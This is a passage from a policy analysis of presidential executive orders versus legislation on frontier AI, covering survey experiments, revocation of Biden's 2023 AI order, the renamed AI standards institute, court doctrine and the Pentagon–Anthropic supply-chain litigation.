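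Lowande points out in *Civic courage in an age of executive action* that executive orders also depend on courts, businesses and state governments behaving as if the president has the claimed power, and that an administration could not enforce every order against people who refused. A voluntary review of AI models depends on such cooperation more than most orders do.

### Proposals that became laws, orders or nothing

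*Policymaking by the Executive* addresses whether orders replace laws more directly than the yearly counts do. It tracks proposals from 1964 to 2010 that the president mentioned in the State of the Union address and at least once elsewhere in public. It records whether each one became a law, became an executive order or got no action.

Proposals that led to action most often became laws. The odds of an order rather than a law varied with polarization in Congress, the president's approval rating, party control and the type of issue. This is useful evidence that presidents had not given up on Congress, at least up to 2010. It is much weaker evidence on whether orders push Congress to legislate, because the three outcomes are alternatives, with no separate category for a proposal that first became an order and later became a law because of that order.

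The study also defines success loosely for orders, counting the president's goal as achieved if any part of an order related to the original proposal. By that standard, Obama's minimum wage order might count as a success even though most low-paid workers got nothing from it.

To test whether executive orders push Congress to legislate, a study could follow each proposal on the same list for several years after an order and compare it with similar proposals on which the president did nothing. Similar proposals would be hard to find, since presidents tend to act alone on bills that are already stuck.

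### Do voters punish a president for acting alone?

Survey experiments avoid part of this problem through random assignment. Reeves and Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, showed about 1,700 American adults short descriptions of three invented presidential candidates without party labels. Candidate Jones wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, Candidate Davis wanted tax breaks for corporations, and Candidate Smith wanted to send more troops to Eastern Europe.

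Some respondents read that the candidate would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency". Others read that the candidate would work with Congress to pass a bill, and a control group read only what the candidate wanted. The table shows how many percentage points lower candidates scored among respondents who read about acting alone.

| Policy | Support, compared with control | Support, compared with a bill | Approval on the issue, compared with control | Approval on the issue, compared with a bill |
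|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | 16 | 12 | 22 | 19 |
| Corporate tax breaks | 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 (not significant) | 12 | 6 |

Respondents did not see the go-it-alone candidates as stronger leaders or better at getting things done. They were also 16 to 22 points less likely than the control group to think these candidates respected the rule of law.

The penalty was largest among people who agreed with the policy. On the troop deployment, Reeves and Rogowski estimate that approval fell 36 points more among people who strongly favored more defense spending than among people who strongly opposed it, although views on defense spending only roughly indicate views on the deployment. Opponents presumably disliked the candidate already. Supporters may also have worried that a later president, Congress or a court would undo the action. If so, some people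 who like an order's content would still want a law, and codification needs that kind of demand.

But comparing an executive order with passing a bill favors Congress, because in practice the alternative to an order is often no action at all. Reeves and Rogowski (2020), in *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict, and Public Evaluations of Direct Presidential Action*, tested this situation in experiments on health care, immigration and international sanctions. In each scenario, Congress had failed to act, and the president either accepted that or acted alone. They again found that acting alone reduced support for the president, often even among people who wanted the policy.

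In the later experiment, the penalty was largest among the policy's opponents. The comparison had also changed, which could explain the reversal. In the 2018 experiment, the candidate pursued the policy either way, so a lower score reflected disapproval of the method. In the later one, opponents who rated the president lower for acting may just have preferred the status quo.

Goehring and Lowande (2024), in *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, found no public penalty for acting by executive order. They surveyed 4,350 adults in September 2020 about Obama and Trump on 15 policy issues, ranging from endangered species to trade barriers. Respondents read that the president had taken a position, had worked with Congress on a bill or had signed an executive order, and saw a matching photograph. Reading about an order made them no less favorable to the president than reading about a position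 or a bill. It also raised by 3 percentage points the share who said they would vote for Trump.

About nine days later, Goehring and Lowande recontacted roughly half of the respondents and told them whether the policy had changed as the president wanted. Approval of the president's handling of the issue was 6 points lower among those who heard that it had failed than among those who heard that it had succeeded. But hearing that it had succeeded did not raise approval beyond what the president had already gained from the announcement.

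That finding fits the substitution argument well. If voters give a president full credit for an order on the day of the signing, the order could reduce public pressure on the issue before anyone knows whether it works. But Goehring and Lowande asked respondents about the president and their vote, not about whether Congress should still pass a law.

### How much of it is partisanship

The 2018 experiment used invented candidates with no party, which isolates the effect of acting alone but removes most of what voters normally use to judge a president. Goehring and Lowande described Obama and Trump, so partisanship could outweigh any dislike of acting alone. They report that party, age, race and sex mostly predicted how people rated the presidents' actions. Partisanship may be why they found no penalty, but they also used more subjects, different wording and pictures, so the cause is uncertain.

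Researchers disagree about why people object to unilateral action. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, who have run their own surveys on the subject, think that party loyalty and views on the policy determine whether people object. Reeves and Rogowski accept that both matter but argue that many Americans also hold a more general belief in the rule of law and the separation of powers. They develop this argument in *No Blank Check* (2022), using surveys and experiments they ran between 2017 and 2020.

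There is evidence that people have a general dislike of unilateral action. The experiments in *The Contextual Determinants of Support for Unilateral Action* (2017), with more than 7,500 people, varied the president, the type of order, the justification and the policy. These details made little difference to support unless the description included openly political factors. In *Respect the Process*, a comparison across countries, Chu and Williamson (2025) also report that acting alone reduces public support, so the reaction isn't limited to recent American politics.

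Across three policy areas, *By All Means* found that people were more willing to let a president use executive power when the president's position was popular, with little sign that this depended on their own party. This suggests that an order addressing a widely shared worry would be the least likely to cause a backlash.

### Whether public opinion restrains presidents

If voters punish presidents for acting alone, presidents should sign fewer orders when their approval is low, but some older counts show that they sign more. In *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism*, Christenson and Kriner (2019) tested whether past approval ratings help predict later orders once past orders are taken into account, and also tested the reverse. They conclude that the public does restrain presidents, and they think this explains why presidents take so few major actions alone even though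 Congress and the courts rarely stop them.

A factor that predicts executive orders may not cause them, however. A scandal or a recession could both lower a president's approval and leave less time for orders. *Public Opinion and Presidents' Unilateral Policy Agendas*, which covers 1954 to 2018, finds that presidents issue more orders on issues the public has come to care about. Presidents look to be responding to the public, but the same public concern would also push members of Congress toward a bill.

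When Christenson and Kriner studied reactions to actual presidential actions in 2017, they found largely no effect on public opinion. Reeves and Rogowski answer that presidents don't sign orders they expect to cause a backlash, so people only get to react to orders that presidents judged safe. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that the public restrains presidents very hard to disprove with real orders. There would be no backlash if presidents always avoided provoking one, but also if the public didn't care.

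Goehring and Lowande raise a more practical objection, that voters can't punish what they don't know about. They cite a count by Christenson and Kriner in which The New York Times mentioned only 15 unilateral actions a year between 2001 and 2018. Most coverage comes at the signing, long before anyone can tell whether the policy has worked. Presidents may therefore gain by announcing popular orders that they never fully carry out.

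*Checking the American Presidency*, a Law & Liberty review of Reeves and Rogowski's book, argues that formal checks provide most of the restraint on presidents. Its examples are the Twenty-second Amendment, which limits presidents to two terms, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which set rules for how agencies make policy. The review attributes both to a Congress alarmed by Franklin Roosevelt's readiness to act alone. If that is right, both are major cases of Congress reasserting its power, and both restricted the executive in general rather than settling any one of Roosevelt's policies.

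Even if the public did penalize a president for acting by executive order, the penalty would fall on the president, while pivotal members of Congress decide whether a bill passes. The penalty might make the president more eager to seek a law instead of relying on an order, but the president's opponents would find it far easier to attack the order than to pass a bill. *Policymaking by the Executive* cites work by Christenson and Kriner showing that members of Congress can reduce public support for some presidential actions by raising constitutional objections.

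States United polled 1,528 American adults in August 2026, and 73 percent said the best way to change public policy is for Congress to pass a bill, while 11 percent chose executive orders. But States United asked about policy in general, and someone who prefers laws in principle may not care whether Congress passes one on a subject the president already seems to have dealt with.

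## How long executive orders last, and what became of the 2023 AI order

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 orders signed between 1937 and January 2021. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI after less than 15 months. Members of Congress have less reason to bargain over an order they expect to end soon, so it matters whether they could have predicted the revocation.

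### What predicts whether an order survives

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which here estimates how likely an order is to be revoked in a given year if it has lasted until then. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order if their views were far from those of the president who signed it. Orders lasted longer if they concerned foreign policy, rested on a recent statute, or came from a president who faced a Congress of the other party. Such orders are probably less controversial to begin with.

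A later study, *Between Two Fires*, also counts amendments. It covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders signed between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them (33 percent) and substantively amended 330 (11 percent). In an average year, an order had a 1.1 percent chance of being revoked.

That chance depended heavily on the sitting president's political strength. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower under divided government, and 83 percent lower when 46 percent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 percent did. Neither factor had a significant effect on amendments, which usually change less and give opponents less to object to. The effects are hard to separate, even with statistical adjustments, because new presidents often have a friendly Congress, tolerable approval ratings and many orders they dislike at the same time.

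In his first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 67 of Biden's orders in a single document.

The AI order had only one of the advantages Thrower identified: Republicans held the House when Biden signed it. It rested on a statute, but Congress had passed that statute in 1950, and both studies count only laws from the year before the order. Biden's successor came from the other party, had just won an election, and had Republican majorities in both chambers. The order was also long and widely reported, and presidents alter such orders more often.

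How long an order lasts also depends on what it does. Presidents have revoked 21 percent of the orders that directly release, move or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders. Revoking an order of the first kind may achieve little. In 2015 Obama ordered police departments to return some military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but in practice this didn't change what the government handed out. Most of what Biden asked agencies to produce on AI was guidelines, reports and proposed rules, which are easier to reverse.

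### Orders that end without revocation

These figures come from official records of what presidents have formally done to each order, so an order that everyone ignores still counts as in force. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked, all at once, more than 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Those revocations account for about 23 percent of the total in Thrower's data, although most of the orders had stopped mattering long before.

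An order can also fail for lack of money, as Obama's order to close Guantánamo did after Congress restricted the funds. Biden's AI order also depended on money from Congress. He told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological and other threats, but only within "available appropriations".

An order that agencies ignore or cannot afford barely changes the fallback policy, even if it stays on the books for decades.

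### What Biden required of AI developers

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its most forceful section used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents demand information from companies. The section gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). This meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

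A company had to describe its training plans and how it protected training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Relevant tests included checks on whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. But the section did not give Commerce the power to stop a release, however bad the results were.

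Until Commerce chose other thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they don't use a cluster's full theoretical capacity.

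Commerce first issued a mandatory survey of developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In the Federal Register (2024) that September, it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. A company planning a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months would have to notify Commerce, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. If it later had nothing to report, it would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

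The reporting burden would have been small. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also noted that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the proposal's use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that parts of Biden's order went beyond the Defense Production Act, which earlier presidents had used for shortages and production crises. Commerce had already addressed that kind of objection in its proposal, citing the act's power to collect information for studies of the industrial base and arguing that military suppliers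 would increasingly depend on these models.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and Commerce never finished the rule. The reporting duty's only visible result was one survey of a small number of companies, so its opponents in Congress had little reason to make concessions to get rid of it.

### One item among 78

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the 2023 AI order, listing it between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons for the revocations concern diversity programs, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and do not mention AI. The administration's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) later put the total at 78 revoked orders and memoranda.

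Revoking the orders did not automatically undo what agencies had done under them. Trump told two senior White House advisers to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Commerce also kept its general power to collect information under the Defense Production Act, because the 2012 order that gave it that power was not among those revoked. A later president could therefore bring back the reports without a new law, as long as the act remained in force.

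### The chip rule that Commerce stopped enforcing

A week before Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes its main parts as wider export controls on advanced chips, new controls on some models' weights, and security requirements for storing the chips. Unlike the reporting duty, the rule did not depend on Executive Order 14110. Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its restrictions varied with the risk officials saw in each group of countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

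On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with some of its requirements. The law firm Thompson Hine reported that a formal notice and a replacement would come later. In the meantime, the under secretary in charge told staff not to enforce the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*.

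In February 2026 Commerce sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review. It had earlier said the project would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and set up a simpler framework. Commerce withdrew the rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

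Commerce could stop enforcing the old rule with an internal instruction, but ten months later it still had not agreed on a new one. A count of formal revocations would not have included this change in policy. Non-enforcement is also easy to reverse, since another administration could withdraw the instruction if the rule were still in place. That gives exporters a reason to want a clear statute, but non-enforcement also lets an administration that dislikes the rule avoid the work of replacing it.

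### The institute under three names

The AI Safety Institute outlived the order that led to it. Biden's order assigned the work on testing guidelines to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and Commerce set up the institute there. The order's section on guidelines does not mention an institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained within NIST. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited this to support from both parties and industry groups.

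The second renaming followed a campaign that Trump began in September 2026 to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, calls the new label part of an effort to shift the narrative about the technology. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, writes that the secretary of homeland security corrected a reporter's use of "AI" during a nationwide halt to air traffic.

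NIST's AI center has changed its name more than the way it works with developers. Under Biden, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Voluntary agreements are still part of the mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks to evaluate. Biden's order covered all three, as well as self-replication, which isn't among the page's examples.

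The institute has kept developing its testing methods. Its publications listed by NIST include work on the statistics of model evaluations and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", open for comment until February 2027. An agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, supports evaluations of AI that the government buys. The institute tested models jointly with its British counterpart under Biden and again in July 2026.

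Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining the department, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the institute's capacity and independence.

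The institute's freedom to publish also became uncertain. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited further reports that the institute had removed documents about its testing agreements. He also complained that it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. It did not stop publishing altogether, since NIST has posted an evaluation of a Chinese model released in mid-August.

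A theoretical paper, *Persistent Unilateral Action*, suggests why a program might survive like this. A group too weak to get a law passed can benefit from a sympathetic president's order, which may start a process that softens opposition and makes the policy last. Budd's letter partly fits that account, because a Republican was defending an office that had grown out of a Democrat's order. But he emphasized competition with China and the value of public research to American companies, so he might have supported such an office under any president. The institute is also less secure than a statute could make it, because the administration can replace its director within days and hold back its reports.

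### What the order did for legislation

The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none. Biden's order was in force for the last 14 months of that Congress. One possible explanation is that the order served as a substitute for legislation, although Biden said at the signing that Congress still needed to act.

The fact that none of these bills passed is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 1 or 2 percent of bills have become law in recent Congresses, so 150 ordinary bills would produce one to three laws. If each bill's chances were independent, the chance that none passed would be 5 to 22 percent. The true chance is probably higher, because many AI bills overlapped and the same few people could block several of them. Congress had also passed none in the ten months before Biden signed the order.

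Polarization and a divided Congress would explain the result even if the order had no effect. Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate, so a bill needed support from both parties even without a filibuster. Because this was true of bills on every subject, it explains the general lack of laws better than the failure of any particular AI bill.

Industry opposition probably mattered more for some bills than for others. Companies had an obvious reason to resist licensing, liability or mandatory tests. They had less reason to oppose giving the institute a basis in law, and MacKenzie counted industry groups among the supporters of this change. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do this, the Future of AI Innovation Act, and the House Science Committee approved another, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, but neither became law.

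Those two bills are the best sign that the order helped legislation along. Both would have codified an institute that existed only because the executive branch had set it up. If the order had mainly worked as a substitute for legislation, Congress should have felt least need to legislate on its most popular result. Instead, bills to codify the institute got through a committee in each chamber. Still, members were already interested in AI before the order. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had started a series of closed forums on AI in September 2023.

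If Biden's order had been a substitute for a law, Trump's revocation of it should have raised demand for one. Almost two years later, Congress still has not passed a statute regulating frontier AI. This is only weak evidence against substitution as the main obstacle to legislation, because the revocation came with a president and a Senate majority less friendly to regulation. By June 2026 Trump had also signed Executive Order 14409, a voluntary scheme with some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, and this partly filled any gap left by the revocation.

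The bargaining models may offer another reason why the order gave Biden so little leverage. The likely alternative was repeal, which the Republican platform promised in July 2024, rather than a new order that both parties would dislike. Democrats who wanted to keep the reporting duty had good reason to seek a law, but Republicans who disliked it could wait for the election and, if they won, get rid of it without conceding anything. If they lost, the duty would require only a few thousand hours of paperwork from some of the world's richest companies.

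## What courts have allowed

Opponents of an executive order can sue, so a member of Congress deciding whether to bargain over the order has to guess how judges will rule. Courts have usually sided with presidents. But recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to apply old statutes to new problems, and most of the statutes available for frontier AI were written before it existed.

### Jackson's three categories

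In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Lawyers now cite Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion more than the majority's. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject, and described three situations. Suppose a president orders that no company may release a frontier model until the Commerce Department approves it.

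The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. An approval order would have that authorization if Congress had passed a law like the pending Senate bill that requires approval before release. That would rule out the objection that the president had acted without Congress, but developers could still argue that publishing a model is speech protected by the First Amendment.

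If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. Administration lawyers would probably say the approval order falls here, since Congress has considered bills to regulate frontier models and enacted none. They would stress national security, but the order would control what private companies sell at home, and the Supreme Court did not allow Truman that kind of control even in wartime.

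If Congress has rejected the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize private property, and Truman had not followed them. The approval order would probably belong here too if Congress had passed a law making model review voluntary. A weak AI law could leave a later president with less power than no law would, so members who want strict rules have reason to be wary of codifying a voluntary program.

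### How often presidents win

In *Power without Persuasion*, Howell counted court challenges to executive orders from the 1940s to 1998 and found that presidents won just over 80 percent of them. Presidents issued thousands of orders in that time but faced fewer than a hundred challenges.

The second Trump administration has had a very different record in the lower courts. The political scientist Adam Bonica counted rulings from May and June 2025 and found that district judges ruled against the administration more than nine times in ten, while the Supreme Court sided with it about as often. His count covers challenges to all kinds of executive action over a few weeks, many at an early stage, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

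Neither count measures how much a president can get away with, because the orders challenged in court aren't a random sample. Suppose a president signs 100 orders, ten of them unlawful. The companies hurt by eight of the unlawful orders decide that suing the government is bad for business, so only the other two are challenged. Activists also bring hopeless challenges to eight lawful orders. The president wins eight of the ten cases, even though judges strike down both unlawful orders they review. The other eight unlawful orders stay in effect.

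Presidents also drop orders their lawyers expect to lose in court, which raises their win rate without making courts more lenient. On frontier AI, the actions that never reach a judge may matter most. A developer that objects to a voluntary review, for example, would struggle to show that the government had forced it to do anything.

### Old statutes, new uses

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not set emission limits designed to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic and political significance. An order that relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require approval of frontier models would clearly be open to challenge under this doctrine. A duty to report information would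 be easier to defend, since the act expressly lets the government collect it.

Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs, and the Court counted that against the agency too. A developer challenging an approval order could use failed licensing bills in the same way. If a president sends Congress a bill and it fails, a later order that does the same thing may therefore be harder to defend in court.

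It was unclear whether the major questions doctrine applied to presidents themselves, especially in foreign affairs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but never mentions tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A president could not now use the act to charge developers a fee for releasing models abroad. The ruling did not affect the act's more familiar uses, such as blocking transactions with foreign companies.

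Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, even on smaller questions, although they must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given the agency. For the previous forty years, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading. If Commerce had finished its rule on quarterly reports from AI developers, a judge would have had to decide independently whether the 1950 act covered those reports. An administration that wants to regulate ambitiously therefore has more reason to seek a new law. Export controls are a partial exception because Congress exempted them from most ordinary challenges to agency action, which matters in the legal dispute over the June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

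Presidents have more freedom, though still limited, when the government is the customer. In 1995 Bill Clinton barred large federal contractors, by executive order, from permanently replacing workers who were lawfully on strike. Senate filibusters had killed bills to impose the same ban on employers generally. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the order because it conflicted with federal labor law, which allows employers to hire permanent replacements.

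No federal statute gives developers a comparable right to release untested models. An order that made safety testing a condition of selling AI to the government would avoid the conflict that led a court to strike down Clinton's order, though the government would still need to link the testing to economical and efficient purchasing. A weak federal standard for AI could create such a conflict if judges read it to mean that companies need do no more than it requires.

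Even a successful challenge may now protect only the company that brought it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that district judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone when an order limited to the plaintiffs would give them full relief. It left room for class actions and did not decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone. The few frontier developers could each afford a lawyer, but the one that sued would face the political backlash alone, and an unlawful approval order could continue to bind competitors that had not sued.

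### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important court fight over executive power and a frontier developer began when the government wanted fewer limits on AI. Much of the record comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The military had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

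On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it as a supplier, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

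Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal designation on March 3. The next day, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

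Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of them, a 2018 law, requires challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
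| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: designation blocked | April 8: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The April ruling shows that judges may give military need a lot of weight before deciding who is right. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. It refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

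### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided nearly everything in Anthropic's favor in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and the Fifth by denying the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the 2010 statute, which covers certain national security systems and does not let him stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier.

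The government's account of the danger changed during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin thought the designation was a pretext, and pointed out that officials prepared the factual basis for it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered it.

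The 2010 law requires a defense secretary who uses this power to decide that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to explain the basis for that decision to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe what alternatives he had considered. The Pentagon called its procedural errors harmless, but Lin disagreed. Congress had not asked for more information, but Lin refused to infer from this that it would have done nothing if properly briefed.

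Anthropic's one failed claim was based on *Youngstown*. The company argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to drop a supplier. Lin held that brief references to procurement laws and to Congress's control of spending did not prove this. Under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a claim that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic won on free speech, fair procedure and the wording of a statute, so the ruling offers little help to a company that the government regulates without first disparaging it.

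The ruling also left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another supplier. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

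### The appeals ruling and the position now

The other designation remained in place after the August victory. A week later, Under Secretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The main dispute was whether a supplier must have bad motives to be a "supply chain risk". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law more broadly, to cover skillful control of a product for any reason. For the majority, the relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted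 in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage, and warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also argues that the law's legislative history weighs against the majority's reliance on a dictionary.

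The different definitions explain only part of the split between the courts. The D.C. Circuit majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments, and it found ample support for a security judgment that Lin had considered a pretext. The rulings depended in large part on how far each court was willing to defer to the military.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).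 The full court has also thrown out a pro-administration decision by Katsas and Rao on mass firings at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (Bloomberg, *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump’s Bid to Dismantle CFPB*).

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defense contractors, though the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

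Congress could reverse the D.C. Circuit's reading by amending the 2018 law to require hostile intent. That change would protect AI companies from the government without regulating frontier AI.

### How a lawsuit changes the bargain

In the earlier numerical example, a president had loosened AI rules from 45 to 35, and an even chance that a court would restore 45 left no room for a law. That assumed both sides agreed on the odds, but lawyers often disagree about them. The president, whose favorite point is 20, will sign any bill below 35 plus 10 times the president's estimate of the chance that the court will restore 45. The senator at 60 will accept any bill above 35 plus 10 times the senator's own estimate of that chance.

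Suppose the president's lawyers see an 80 percent chance that the president will lose in court, while the senator's lawyers put that chance at only 20 percent. The president will sign bills below 43 and the senator will accept bills above 37, so they can agree on anything in between. If each side instead expects to win, the president will sign only bills below 37 and the senator will accept only bills above 43, so they can't agree on any bill. A lawsuit helps produce a law when both sides are afraid of losing it, but most litigants don't sound that pessimistic in public.

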